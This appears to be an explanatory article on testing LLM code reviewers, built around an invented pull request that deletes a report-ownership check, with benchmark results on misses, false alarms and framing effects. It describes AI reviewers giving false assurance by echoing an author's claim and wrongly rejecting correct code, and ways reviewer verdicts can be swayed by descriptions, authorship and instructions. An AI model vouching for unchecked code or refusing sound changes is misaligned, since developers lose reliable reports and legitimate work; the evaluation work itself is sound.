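# How automated code reviewers fail, and how to test and correct them

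## What an automated reviewer receives, what it returns, and how each part can be wrong

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Reviewers look for defects, enforce conventions and learn how their colleagues' code works. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal inspection meetings that Fagan introduced in 1976, through patches on mailing lists, to the web pages where most teams now do it. Language models have recently begun to review code too. An automated reviewer is a language-model system that reads a proposed change and returns comments, a decision, or both. Its reviews are hard to judge because each has several parts, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right.

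The usual unit of review is the pull request, a set of code changes that a programmer proposes to merge into the shared copy of the program, with a title and a description. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists what reviewers find there: the description and discussion, the commits (the saved steps of the work, each with its own message), the results of automated checks, and the diff. The diff shows the lines that the change adds, marked with a plus sign, and the lines it removes, marked with a minus sign, with unmarked, unchanged lines around them for context. Any information that accompanies the diff, such as the title, description, commit messages, and author, is metadata. The automated checks usually include the test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

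Later sections also use the following invented pull request. The program stores reports for many customers, each with their own project, and the pull request changes the function that downloads a report for a user.

```diff
Title: Simplify report download
Description: Removes a redundant check. The access middleware already
enforces project permissions on every /projects/ route.

reports/download.py
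@@ -18,6 +18,4 @@
 def download_report(request, project_id, report_id):
     report = Report.get(report_id)
-    if report.project_id != project_id:
-        raise NotFound()
     log_download(request.user, report)
     return FileResponse(report.path)

tests/test_download.py
@@ -31,7 +31,3 @@
 def test_member_can_download(client):
     client.login(member_of=7)
     assert client.get("/projects/7/reports/70").status == 200
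-
-def test_report_of_another_project_is_refused(client):
-    client.login(member_of=7)
-    assert client.get("/projects/7/reports/120").status == 404
```

An address such as `/projects/7/reports/70` carries two numbers, one for the project and one for the report. The old function fetched the report, compared its project with the project in the address, and answered "not found" (status 404) if they differed. The change removes that comparison. It also removes the test in which a member of project 7 asks for report 120, which belongs to project 12, and must not get it. The author's reason is that the middleware, code that runs before a request reaches its function, already does the job. The middleware sits in a file that the pull request leaves alone:

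```python
def require_membership(request, project_id):
    if not request.user.is_member_of(project_id):
        raise Forbidden()
```

So the author is nearly right. The middleware checks that the user belongs to the project in the URL, but not that the report belongs to that project. Once the change merges, a member of project 7 can put any report number after `/projects/7/reports/` and read another customer's file. The test suite passes because the one test that would have failed has been removed.

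### What enters the model's context

A model can judge only the text in its context, which the surrounding software supplies or lets it fetch. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* is a template for running the company's coding agent, Codex, as a reviewer. Its script sends Codex the names of the repository and the two branches, the list of changed files, the diff with five unchanged lines around each change, and an instruction to act as a reviewer and flag only problems that the pull request introduces. The script doesn't send the pull request's title or description, so on the invented change Codex would start without the author's claim about the middleware. It would still see the branch name, which the author also picks and which might well be `remove-redundant-check`.

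Without the description, a reviewer may not know why a change was made, and so can't easily tell a deliberate removal from an accidental one. Kamalı and colleagues call this missing rationale the main difficulty for human reviewers. If the description is included, the change's author supplies part of the evidence the reviewer uses to decide. A later section covers tests of how much that affects the verdict.

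The reviewer may also receive reports from other tools, such as static analysers, which search code for known bad patterns without running it. GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) announced that the company's reviewer would combine a language model with two static analysers, CodeQL and ESLint. In OpenAI's worked example, *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), a managing agent picks specialist agents to investigate the code behind each finding from two others, Semgrep and Bandit. These reports help when the analyser has a pattern for the flaw. An analyser might well report nothing on the invented change, because the code left after the deletion is an ordinary lookup.

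The reviewer also receives the team's standing instructions, which most products read from files in the repository. According to GitHub, Copilot reads them from the branch under review so that a team can try out new instructions before merging them. This also lets the author of a pull request edit the reviewer's rules in the same pull request. Copilot skips log files, SVG images and dependency files such as `package.json`, so they never reach the model.

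An agentic reviewer can open other files, run commands or execute code before it answers. On the invented change, it could search for the middleware, read its three lines and compare them with what the author wrote. With permission to execute code, it could restore the deleted test, run it against the new version and see report 120 come out. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this design, which they built at OpenAI, with the older one that gives the model a diff and perhaps some surrounding code. The older design is the fastest, but it often omits important context from the rest of the codebase, including, in the invented case, the only file that settles the question.

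Several products add a second pass to filter findings. Anthropic's *Code Review* runs multiple agents in parallel over the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different kind of problem, then checks the candidate findings against the code's actual behavior before posting any. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta in which one model collects possible issues and another scores each from 0 to 10, after which the system discards the weak ones. This kind of second pass removes bad findings but can't add issues that the first pass missed.

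A reviewer with access to the repository may still fail to open the right file, and it can also lose that access. For example, if an organisation has disabled the GitHub-hosted machines that run Copilot's agentic functions and has not set up its own, Copilot falls back to a more limited review.

### What comes back

The verdict is the reviewer's decision to approve or block the change. GitHub offers three formal actions (approve, request changes, comment), and automated reviewers use them differently. OpenAI's template makes Codex choose between "patch is correct" and "patch is incorrect", with a confidence between 0 and 1, but the script posts the answer as an ordinary comment, which doesn't block the change by itself. Anthropic's reviewer reports through a check that always ends as "neutral", even when the review crashed or ran out of time. Copilot leaves a comment by default. According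 to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), since September administrators have been able to count its approval toward the number a repository requires, and can restrict this to certain file paths. The feature is in public preview and off by default.

The diagnosis is the reviewer's account of what is wrong, where, and with what consequence. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes an unusually full diagnosis, from a tool that scans whole codebases rather than pull requests. That diagnosis includes a title, severity, category, the file and lines, the evidence, how an attacker would exploit the flaw, and how to repair it. Under OpenAI's template, Codex returns only a title, explanation, confidence, priority, and file and line range.

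A comment can't be placed on a deleted line, because the template attaches each comment to the new version of the file, where deleted lines have no number. A finding about the missing comparison therefore has to go on a neighbouring line that remains.

In Claude Security, a finding's severity depends on how exploitable the flaw is in that particular codebase, so the same kind of flaw can be rated high in one program and medium in another. Severity can also determine which findings are posted. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only findings of its two highest priorities on GitHub. Scope also limits what a reviewer reports. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, leaves out missing test coverage unless a team asks for it. An empty review can therefore mean that the reviewer found nothing, found something but rated it too low to post, or wasn't asked to look for the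 problem.

Many reviewers also propose a fix. GitHub lets the author apply Copilot's suggestions in a few clicks, so a wrong fix is about as easy to accept as a right one.

### Two classes of vulnerability

A vulnerability class is a kind of security weakness. The common reference is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and in which every class has a number. Classes differ a great deal in how much a reviewer must know to recognise them, and two ways of fetching an invoice from a database show the difference:

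```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = " + invoice_id)
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [invoice_id])
```

The upper line pastes the user's input into the database command. Someone who types `0 OR 1=1` instead of a number gets every invoice, because the database treats the typed text as part of the command. This is called SQL injection. A reader can suspect it from that line alone, without knowing what the company does or who its customers are. The lower line is the standard fix. It passes the value separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

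A query of the cured kind is the example in MITRE's *CWE-639*, the entry for a quite different class, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. The web page in the example offers each user a list of their own invoices. An attacker ignores the list, asks for some other number, and gets someone else's invoice, because the program never checks whose it is. Nothing in the line is faulty as such, and in a public catalogue of spare parts it would be fine. Whether it is a vulnerability depends on who may see which record, and on whether some other piece of code has already checked. (Programmers also call this class IDOR or BOLA, though MITRE treats both terms as overlapping with it rather than equivalent.)

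MITRE notes that static analysis can find some instances by tracing outside input to where the program uses it. But the permission rule may not be in the code. Anthropic's sample instruction file for its reviewer includes one such rule, a check that database queries are "scoped to the caller's tenant". A tenant is one customer among many on a shared system.

The flaw in the invented pull request is an example of CWE-639. GCVE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a June 2026 advisory about a similar flaw in a real platform, whose addresses also contain a workspace number and a project number. The platform accepted any project number without checking that the project belonged to the workspace, so users could read, change and delete other people's projects.

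### Five reviews of the same change

Suppose an automated reviewer approves the invented change and writes, "Good cleanup. The middleware already enforces project permissions, so this check was redundant." The reviewer has let a defective change through, which is called a miss. Its comment is also a false assurance, an untrue statement that the code is safe or that a needed check exists. The reviewer has only copied the author's claim that the middleware covers the case, but to the person merging, the two statements look like independent confirmations. Someone who had meant to open the middleware file may no longer bother. Trębacz and colleagues warn of this habit of taking a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

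Another reviewer approves the change but asks for a docstring and a clearer variable name. It misses the same problem, though it makes no false statement about the middleware. The author makes the small corrections and resolves the comments. To a colleague who glances at the page later, those comments look like signs of a careful review, so nobody has a reason to go back to the two deleted lines.

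Blocking a change can be as useless as approving it if the reviewer reports the wrong problem. The target vulnerability is the defect that a test case is known to contain and that the reviewer should identify. Any other reported problem, real or not, is an off-target finding. Suppose a change lets customers read each other's reports, but the reviewer blocks it because `Report.get` supposedly pastes `report_id` into an SQL command. If the injection flaw doesn't exist, the author shows that the query is safe, a colleague overrides the block, and the change merges. If it does exist, the author fixes it, which is a real gain, and the change then merges. Either way, customers can still read each other's reports. A test that recorded only verdicts would count this review as a success.

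A block is closer to correct if it gives the right class, CWE-639, but places the flaw in `list_reports`, a function elsewhere in the file that already filters by project. The author opens `list_reports`, finds the filter, and either dismisses the comment as a mistake or adds a second, pointless filter and marks the comment as resolved. A careful author might also check the neighbouring functions, so this review is more useful than the one about injection, but only to an author who keeps reading after finding that the reviewer was wrong.

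The useful review blocks the change and explains why: "`download_report` no longer verifies that the report belongs to the project in the address. `require_membership` checks the user's membership of that project and never examines the report. A member of project 7 can request `/projects/7/reports/120` and receive a file from project 12. The deleted test covered this case. Restore both." This is an attributable block, a blocking verdict whose diagnosis identifies the target vulnerability and supports it with evidence from the code. The author can confirm the diagnosis without trusting the reviewer, by reading three lines of middleware or sending one request, and the proposed repair fixes the vulnerability.

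### Failures by part of the review

Inputs, severities and repairs can also be wrong, in ways those five reviews don't show. The table lists these errors alongside errors in the verdict and diagnosis.

| Part | Failure | How it would look on the invented change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The deciding evidence never reaches the model | The reviewer gets the diff alone and cannot open the middleware |
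| Verdict | Miss | The change merges without its ownership check |
| Verdict | False alarm: an objection to code that does not have the alleged defect | The author restores the check, and the reviewer still objects that it is missing |
| Diagnosis | Off-target finding | The reviewer reports SQL injection |
| Diagnosis | Right class, wrong place | The reviewer blames `list_reports` |
| Diagnosis | No supporting evidence | The comment reads "possible access-control issue", and the author cannot tell what to check |
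| Assurance | False assurance | The reviewer vouches for the middleware without having read it |
| Severity | Too low a rating | The reviewer finds the flaw, ranks it third, and the software never posts it |
| Repair | A repair that leaves the flaw in place | The reviewer proposes a membership check, which the middleware already performs |

False alarms need a separate test case, because the defective change cannot reveal all of them. A reviewer that objected to every edit of access-control code would block the invented pull request, and if its stock comment happened to mention a missing ownership check, it would appear to have identified the problem. It would also block the corrected version with the same comment, and only that second result would show that the first was a coincidence.

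## Measure misses and false alarms first

Testing starts with a baseline of how often the reviewer misses known defects and objects to correct code when nobody is trying to mislead it. Later tests are hard to interpret without one. For example, if a reviewer approves the invented pull request, the author's remark about the middleware may have swayed it, or it may overlook missing ownership checks regardless of the description. Only a baseline can separate the two explanations.

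### Collecting the cases

The best source of cases is the project's own history. Each bug fix or security advisory leads back to an earlier change that introduced the flaw, and `git blame`, which shows the commit that last altered each line, often finds that change. It doesn't help when the fix only adds lines, as fixes for missing checks often do, because there is no faulty old line to look up. If the check once existed, as in the invented pull request, searching the history for its text with `git log -S` will find the commit that deleted it. Otherwise, someone has to read through the history.

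Every defective change then needs a partner without the defect. A test that shows the reviewer both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the same code is a paired test. The two versions should look as alike as possible, so that only the flaw distinguishes them. For the invented pull request, simply putting the deleted lines back won't do, since that leaves an empty diff and nothing to review. A better partner tidies the same function but moves the check into a helper:

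```python
def get_project_report(project_id, report_id):
    report = Report.get(report_id)
    if report.project_id != project_id:
        raise NotFound()
    return report

def download_report(request, project_id, report_id):
    report = get_project_report(project_id, report_id)
    log_download(request.user, report)
    return FileResponse(report.path)
```

This diff also removes the comparison from `download_report`, but members of project 7 still can't get report 120. A reviewer that reports a missing ownership check here too has reacted to the deleted lines without working out what the new code does. For the baseline, both versions get the same neutral description, such as "Simplify report download".

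The reviewer should receive the repository as it stood just before the change, with all later commits removed. Otherwise an agentic reviewer that can read the project's history might find the fix there. It should also have the same surrounding code, tools, instructions and severity settings it has in daily use, so that the test counts only findings the software would post.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each case should run several times, perhaps five. The score for a case is the share of runs in which the reviewer got it right. Counting a defect as found because one run out of five found it would flatter the reviewer, which normally gets one look at each pull request. The record of each run should include the comments as well as the verdict, since a reviewer can block a defective change over something else entirely. (A later section takes up that problem,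 along with MalPR-Bench, a benchmark that bears on it.)

### Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate

Recall is the share of defective changes that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct changes that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right:

```text
recall           = defective changes flagged / all defective changes
false-alarm rate = correct changes flagged   / all correct changes
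precision        = defective changes flagged / all changes flagged
```

A reviewer can score perfectly on either misses or false alarms and still be useless. The table shows what four imaginary reviewers would score on 100 pairs, or 200 changes. A pair counts as correct only if the reviewer flags the vulnerable version and passes the repaired one.

| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Pairs right |
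|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | none to compute | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 25 |
| Flags 85 vulnerable and 10 repaired versions | 85% | 10% | 89% | 75 to 85 |

The reviewer that flags everything never misses a defect, so it would rank first on a test of only defective code. But it gets none of the 100 pairs right, because it also flags every repaired version.

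Half of the changes in a paired test are defective, but far fewer are in ordinary work, so the reviewer in the last row would be less precise there than in the test, where it did well. Suppose a team proposes 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a vulnerability. With a recall of 85%, the reviewer blocks 17 of the 20. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also blocks 98 of the 980 sound changes. Only 17 of its 115 blocks are correct, a precision of about 15%, compared with 89% in the paired test. A team that gets nearly six false blocks for every correct one will probably start overriding them out of habit.

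Catching all 20 vulnerable changes would raise the reviewer's precision only to 17%. For half of its blocks to be right at its present recall, its false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 1.7%. A hundred repaired versions are too few to measure a rate that low, since they would produce only one or two false alarms. Ordinary merged changes with no reported problems can enlarge the sample, though a few of them will contain undiscovered defects.

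### Problems that human reviewers caught

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure recall on real pull requests. They use opposite kinds of problems, and neither gives a false-alarm rate for correct code.

To build c-CRAB, the benchmark in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) started with 1,313 comments by human reviewers on 671 pull requests. GPT-5.2 filtered out questions, praise and other comments that no test could check, then turned each remaining complaint into a small test program. Each test had to fail on the code as first proposed and pass on the code after its author had dealt with the comment. A coding agent (Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6) then received the human comment and tried to fix the code without seeing the test. The researchers kept a test only if the agent's fix passed it, which left 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

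To score an automated reviewer, the researchers give the same coding agent that reviewer's comments in place of the human's and run the tests on the revised code, so a comment doesn't have to match the human's wording to count. In one pull request to python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots, new code examined `keyboard[0][0]` before checking that the keyboard's rows were lists. A human reviewer warned that the input `[1]` would crash it. Codex made the same point in such different words that the two comments scored zero on a standard measure of shared phrases. The coding agent followed Codex's comment and produced code that passed the test.

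Claude Code's reviews led to a pass on 32.1% of the tests, Devin Review's on 24.8%, PR-Agent's on 23.1% and Codex's on 20.1%. At least one of the four succeeded on 41.5% of the tests. These scores date quickly because the products' makers can replace the underlying models at any time. The human reviewers scored 100% only because the researchers had discarded every case in which the human comment failed to produce a passing fix.

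Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the source text for the expected change, and only 42 run the code and check what it does. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each pass 38.1% of those 42. Claude Code leads overall because it does better on the tests that inspect text, passing 30.7% to Codex's 16.1%. It also wrote 7.3 comments per pull request to Codex's 1.8, which gave it more chances to mention the right thing.

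The result of such a test also depends on the repair the reviewer proposes. In a pull request to PostHog, an analytics product, a new database field held a list of column names, each up to 200 characters long. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code also objected to the limit, but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. Claude Code failed because the test checks for `TextField`. Zhang and colleagues consider this a strength of their method, since a higher limit only postpones the problem. That is reasonable, but a failed test doesn't show whether the reviewer overlooked the problem or found it and proposed a weak fix. Anyone who copies the method should also run the coding agent with no review at all, because it may repair some of the code unprompted.

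c-CRAB gives no credit for a valid comment that no human made. To see how much this matters, two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them, or 84%, useful. Six pull requests is a small sample. Still, it suggests that the tools score low largely because they raise different points from human reviewers, and a comparison of topics supports this. The tools commented more on edge cases and tests, and less on design, documentation and maintainability.

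### Defects that human reviewers let through

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses bugs that had already got past review. The researchers started with SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects with the patch that fixed each bug. For each patch, Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether a more careful review might have prevented the bug. The researchers then ran `git blame` on the lines that the patch modified and kept the bug only if they could trace those lines to exactly one pull request. Of 2,294 bugs, 584 remained, and the published tests use a subset of 174 from a human-checked part of SWE-bench. Patches that only add lines leave little for `git blame` to trace, so the collection may well include too few bugs caused by missing checks.

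GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B each reviewed the 174 pull requests in two ways. One was a single pass over the title, description and diff. The other added rounds in which the model reread its own review and looked for bugs it had missed. The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer. Three other models judged whether any comment identified the known defect.

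With the extra rounds, GPT-5.2 found 33.0% of the defects and GPT-5-mini 33.7%, averaged over the three judges. Gemma 4 31B found 21.6%, GPT-OSS 20B 13.4% and Gemini Code Assist 8.1%. The two GPT models found nearly half of the high-severity defects and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

A third is a low score, but all of these bugs had reached the main code despite whatever review they received at the time. Current reviewers could score higher, because none of the four models could open other files or run code, and GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-5.4, one of the judges. But the scores may also be too high, because SWE-bench's bugs and fixes are public and a model may have seen some of them in training. The results don't measure security review, since the benchmark labels none of the 174 defects as security defects.

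Sample size also matters. With GPT-5.4 as judge, GPT-5.2 scored 34.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.6% to 42.0%. A team with only 50 cases of its own would get an interval of roughly 20% to 46% around a similar score, which is too wide to choose between most products.

Pereira and colleagues also measured how many comments were useful, whether or not they concerned the known defect. Gemini Code Assist found only about one defect in twelve, yet 78% of its comments were rated useful. A team that asked its developers whether they liked the comments might never discover how many defects the tool missed, because developers can rate only the comments they receive. The helpfulness rate of about 60% that Wong and colleagues report for Meta's reviewer has the same limitation.

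Usefulness is also hard to measure consistently. After the extra rounds, the judges rated anywhere from 42% to 98% of GPT-5-mini's comments useful. Their instructions reserved the label "noise" for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful. Under stricter instructions, the share of GPT-5.2's comments that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated useful fell from 89.5% to 50.7%, while the share of defects found barely changed, from 32.2% to 32.8%. Three experienced developers who labelled 60 comments also disagreed often, with agreement between pairs ranging from 48% to 75%. A team comparing two reviewers should therefore use the same judge and the same instructions for both.

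The extra rounds raised recall for all four models, although the gain for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be chance. The prompt for those rounds told the model that reporting a possible bug is better than missing a real one. That instruction could easily have produced more objections to sound code, but every pull request in CR-Bench-v2 contains a defect, so the results can't show whether it did.

In *GitHub’s Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2026) tested whether Copilot's review feature, a commercial product, catches security flaws. They gave it code with known vulnerabilities from open-source projects in several languages. It frequently missed SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run scripts in another user's browser) and insecure deserialization (rebuilding program objects from data that an attacker may have tampered with), and commented mainly on minor matters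 such as style and typos. The misses on SQL injection are the most surprising, since a reader can often suspect that flaw from a single line. Amro and Alalfi first released the study in September 2025, so it describes a version at least a year old, but the results are a good reason to test the current version on the same three classes.

### How missing context distorts the score

A test can also make a detector look worse than it is. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, argue that many earlier tests did this by showing the model a single function on its own. One of their examples is a C function that keeps a running message length in a variable too small to hold it, so that long messages overrun the memory set aside for them. The fix uses a larger variable. When GPT-4o was shown only the fixed function, it warned that the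 call to `erealloc`, which requests memory, might fail and return a null pointer. This was a false alarm, because `erealloc` stops the program when it fails, but it was a reasonable guess for a model that hadn't been shown the definition of `erealloc`.

The researchers assembled 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from 364 projects, along with the functions, types and variables each pair depends on. They tested 13 models, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families plus OpenAI's o3-mini, on 400 of the pairs. Without the surrounding code, most models were right 50% to 55% of the time, about the same as random guessing. With the surrounding code, and under a different scoring method, DeepSeek-R1 was right 67% of the time. It judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its precision was close to 80%, but its recall was just under 50%.

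The added context doesn't explain all of that improvement, because the researchers already knew the flaw when they selected the extra code. They traced which statements were relevant to it, marked those statements in the prompt, and told the model to analyze only those. Nobody can do this for a new pull request, where finding the right lines is most of the work.

The scoring changed too. It became stricter on vulnerable code, where the model now had to identify the actual cause, and more lenient on repaired code, where a false alarm counted only if the model flagged the flaw that the patch had fixed. If the model flagged something else, the software prompted it to ignore that and try again, up to four times. The reason for this rule is that the other findings may have been correct or, as with `erealloc`, reasonable. But a developer would have received every one of them as a comment. The researchers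 also ran the models with the added context under the old scoring, but their main argument compares the two extremes, in which both the context and the scoring differ.

The precision of nearly 80% also comes from a test in which half the code is vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1's published results imply a recall of about 47% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%. On the 1,000 changes in the earlier example, it would block about 9 of the 20 vulnerable changes and about 127 of the 980 sound ones, so its precision would be about 7%.

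Scores also varied with the kind of flaw. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, was about 0.7 for incorrect calculations and for mishandled resources such as memory. It was about 0.6 for improper access control, the broad class that includes the flaw in the invented pull request.

Li and colleagues also read the 21 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged a repaired function and DeepSeek-V3, a related model without special training in reasoning, did not. DeepSeek-R1 missed the repair in two cases. In the other 19 it identified the repair but wrongly judged it inadequate, in six of them after first reaching the right answer. More context wouldn't necessarily prevent errors of this kind.

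### Objections to correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms directly. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. Five models then read the task and one solution and judged, without running the code, whether it met the requirement. The shortest prompt asked for yes or no. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected version. (The paper calls the rejection of correct code a "false negative", which is easy to confuse with a miss.)

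The table gives the percentage of correct solutions that each model rejected in the two larger collections.

| Model | HumanEval, yes or no only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, yes or no only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
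| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 74.3 |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions. The longest prompt increased these wrong rejections in every row, and also on QuixBugs. Asking for an explanation without a fix made GPT-4o and Llama reject many more correct solutions, but on MBPP it reduced Mistral's wrong rejections from 60.9% to 47.8%.

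The harsher prompts caught some extra bugs. Between the shortest prompt and the longest, the number of buggy MBPP solutions that GPT-4o accepted fell from 19 to almost none, but the number of correct solutions it rejected rose from 184 to 451. That is a poor trade when half of the code is buggy, and it would be far worse in a project where 2% of changes are buggy.

The smaller differences in the table may not be real. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt, as the baseline for a remedy, and some of the numbers are quite different. Gemini rejected 34.1% of the correct HumanEval solutions in one set and 25.0% in the other, which is slightly below its rate with the shortest prompt. Claude rejected 36.0% in one and 46.0% in the other. GPT-4o and Llama rejected far more correct solutions with the longest prompt both times, so the effect looks reliable for them but not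 for Gemini. A team that ran its own comparison only once could easily pick the wrong prompt.

More deliberation does not always lead to more objections. When Li and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait", it found fewer of the real vulnerabilities. Changing the prompt or reasoning setting can make a reviewer raise more objections or fewer, so each change calls for rerunning the baseline on both defective and correct code.

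Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 model explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the supposed problem was a fault in the logic, often with no example of an input that would go wrong. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Most of the rest were mistaken claims about boundary conditions or misreadings of the task, and complaints about style or speed were rare. An author who believes these explanations may make needless edits to a correct change.

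A team can't assume these percentages hold for pull requests. The study's tasks are short, self-contained functions with written requirements, whereas a pull request often has only a loose description and is part of a large program. Some of the models are also well behind current ones. Still, the study gives teams good reason to measure a reviewer's false alarms before letting it block anything.

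Jin and Chen tried to correct wrong rejections by running the code. When a model rejects a solution and proposes a fix, their filter runs the original and the fix on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. If the original passes and the fix fails, or if both pass and behave alike, the filter overturns the rejection. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. Across the five models, the average rate of wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. In most cases, the share of buggy solutions accepted rose slightly, by up to about 2.5 percentage points.

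The filter depends on good tests. These collections include tests written to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but a pull request may not. Suppose a reviewer correctly blocks the invented change and proposes restoring the ownership check. The author deleted the only test that distinguishes the two versions, so both pass the remaining tests. Unless one of the extra tests happens to request another project's report, the filter will treat the restored check as unnecessary and approve the change.

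## Test whether the description, the author or the question changes the verdict

In the baseline test, every change had the same neutral description and no author's name. In daily use, the reviewer may see a confident description, the author's name and a scanner's report, and it always follows an instruction that someone on the team wrote. None of these affects what the code does, but if any of them affects the verdict, the baseline scores hold only for the context in which the team measured them.

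### One change in several contexts

The test reuses the pairs from the baseline. The code stays exactly as it was, and the tester changes one piece of the surrounding text, once to something reassuring and once to something alarming. For the invented pull request, the contexts might be these:

| What varies | Reassuring | Neutral | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "Routine tidying of the report code" | "Simplify report download" | "Touches the code that decides who gets a report" |
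| Author | A senior security engineer | Not given | A contributor with no earlier changes |
| Instruction | "Confirm that this change follows our security rules" | "Review this change" | "Find violations of our security rules" |
| Earlier result | "Security scan: passed" | Not given | "Security scan: failed" |

The vulnerable and the repaired version get the same text, so the reviewer can't tell from it which version it has received. The author's original remark about the middleware wouldn't belong here, because it is a claim about the code that a reviewer could check. The next section covers tests that use false claims of that kind.

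The table and the neutral context give nine contexts in total. Running the reviewer five times on each of the two versions in every context takes 90 reviews per pair, so a team may want to start with the rows that matter for its own product. The author's name can't affect the verdict if the reviewer never receives it.

Susceptibility is the difference between the flagging rates in the two opposed contexts:

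```text
susceptibility = share flagged in the alarming context
               - share flagged in the reassuring context
```

The tester calculates the gap separately for the vulnerable versions, where it is a difference in recall, and for the repaired versions, where it is a difference in the false-alarm rate. A positive gap means that the reviewer flags more code when the context is alarming, as expected, and a negative gap means that it flags less.

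Susceptibility can be zero even if the context affects the verdicts. If ten verdicts change from approve to block and ten change from block to approve, the totals stay the same. The tester should therefore also count the changes in each direction. Some verdicts would change on any rerun, and the five neutral runs show how many.

### Eight models and three kinds of context

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran this test on eight models in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code, each with its repaired version, plus 1,242 vulnerable pieces in Java and 970 in Python without repaired versions. Each model saw one piece of code at a time, usually a single function, and had to say whether it was vulnerable, on which line, and why, in at most ten words.

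The researchers varied three things, each in two wordings. One was the author's standing. In the first wording, they attributed the code either to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, or to a newly hired junior developer. In the second, which was unrelated to security, they attributed it either to a long-standing contributor known for efficient code or to a newcomer whose previous contribution was rejected as inefficient.

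To vary the task, the researchers began an otherwise identical request with a reminder either that recognising safe code avoids needless delays or that a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach. They also varied the request itself, asking the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them. Finally, they added an earlier verdict to the prompt. In the stronger version, an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. In the milder one, the code had or had not passed the checks before merging.

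The table gives the gap in recall on the C and C++ code, in percentage points.

| Model | Author: security standing | Author: track record | Task: consequences | Task: verify or find violations | Earlier verdict: SAFE or VULNERABLE | Earlier checks: passed or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +13 | +21 | +36 | +15 | +9 | +10 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 | +46 | +35 | +30 | +41 | +20 |
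| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 | +17 | +20 | +22 | +25 | +17 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +22 | +11 | +26 | +30 | +28 | +10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 | +26 | +30 | +26 | −9 | +22 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | +1 | +21 | +11 | −9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 0 | +14 | +17 | +28 | +10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | 0 | +20 | +6 | +4 | +8 |

Across the three languages, 133 of the 144 gaps were statistically significant. The average susceptibility was 18.4% for the author's standing, 33.2% for the task and 23.5% for the earlier verdict. These averages are relative to each model's recall with a neutral prompt and ignore the direction of the gap. The sentence about consequences changed the recall of both DeepSeek and Gemini by about 20 points. That is a relative change of 61% for DeepSeek, which found only 33% of the vulnerabilities with a neutral prompt, but 22% for Gemini, which found 92%. A team comparing reviewers should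 therefore look at both the gap in points and the relative figure.

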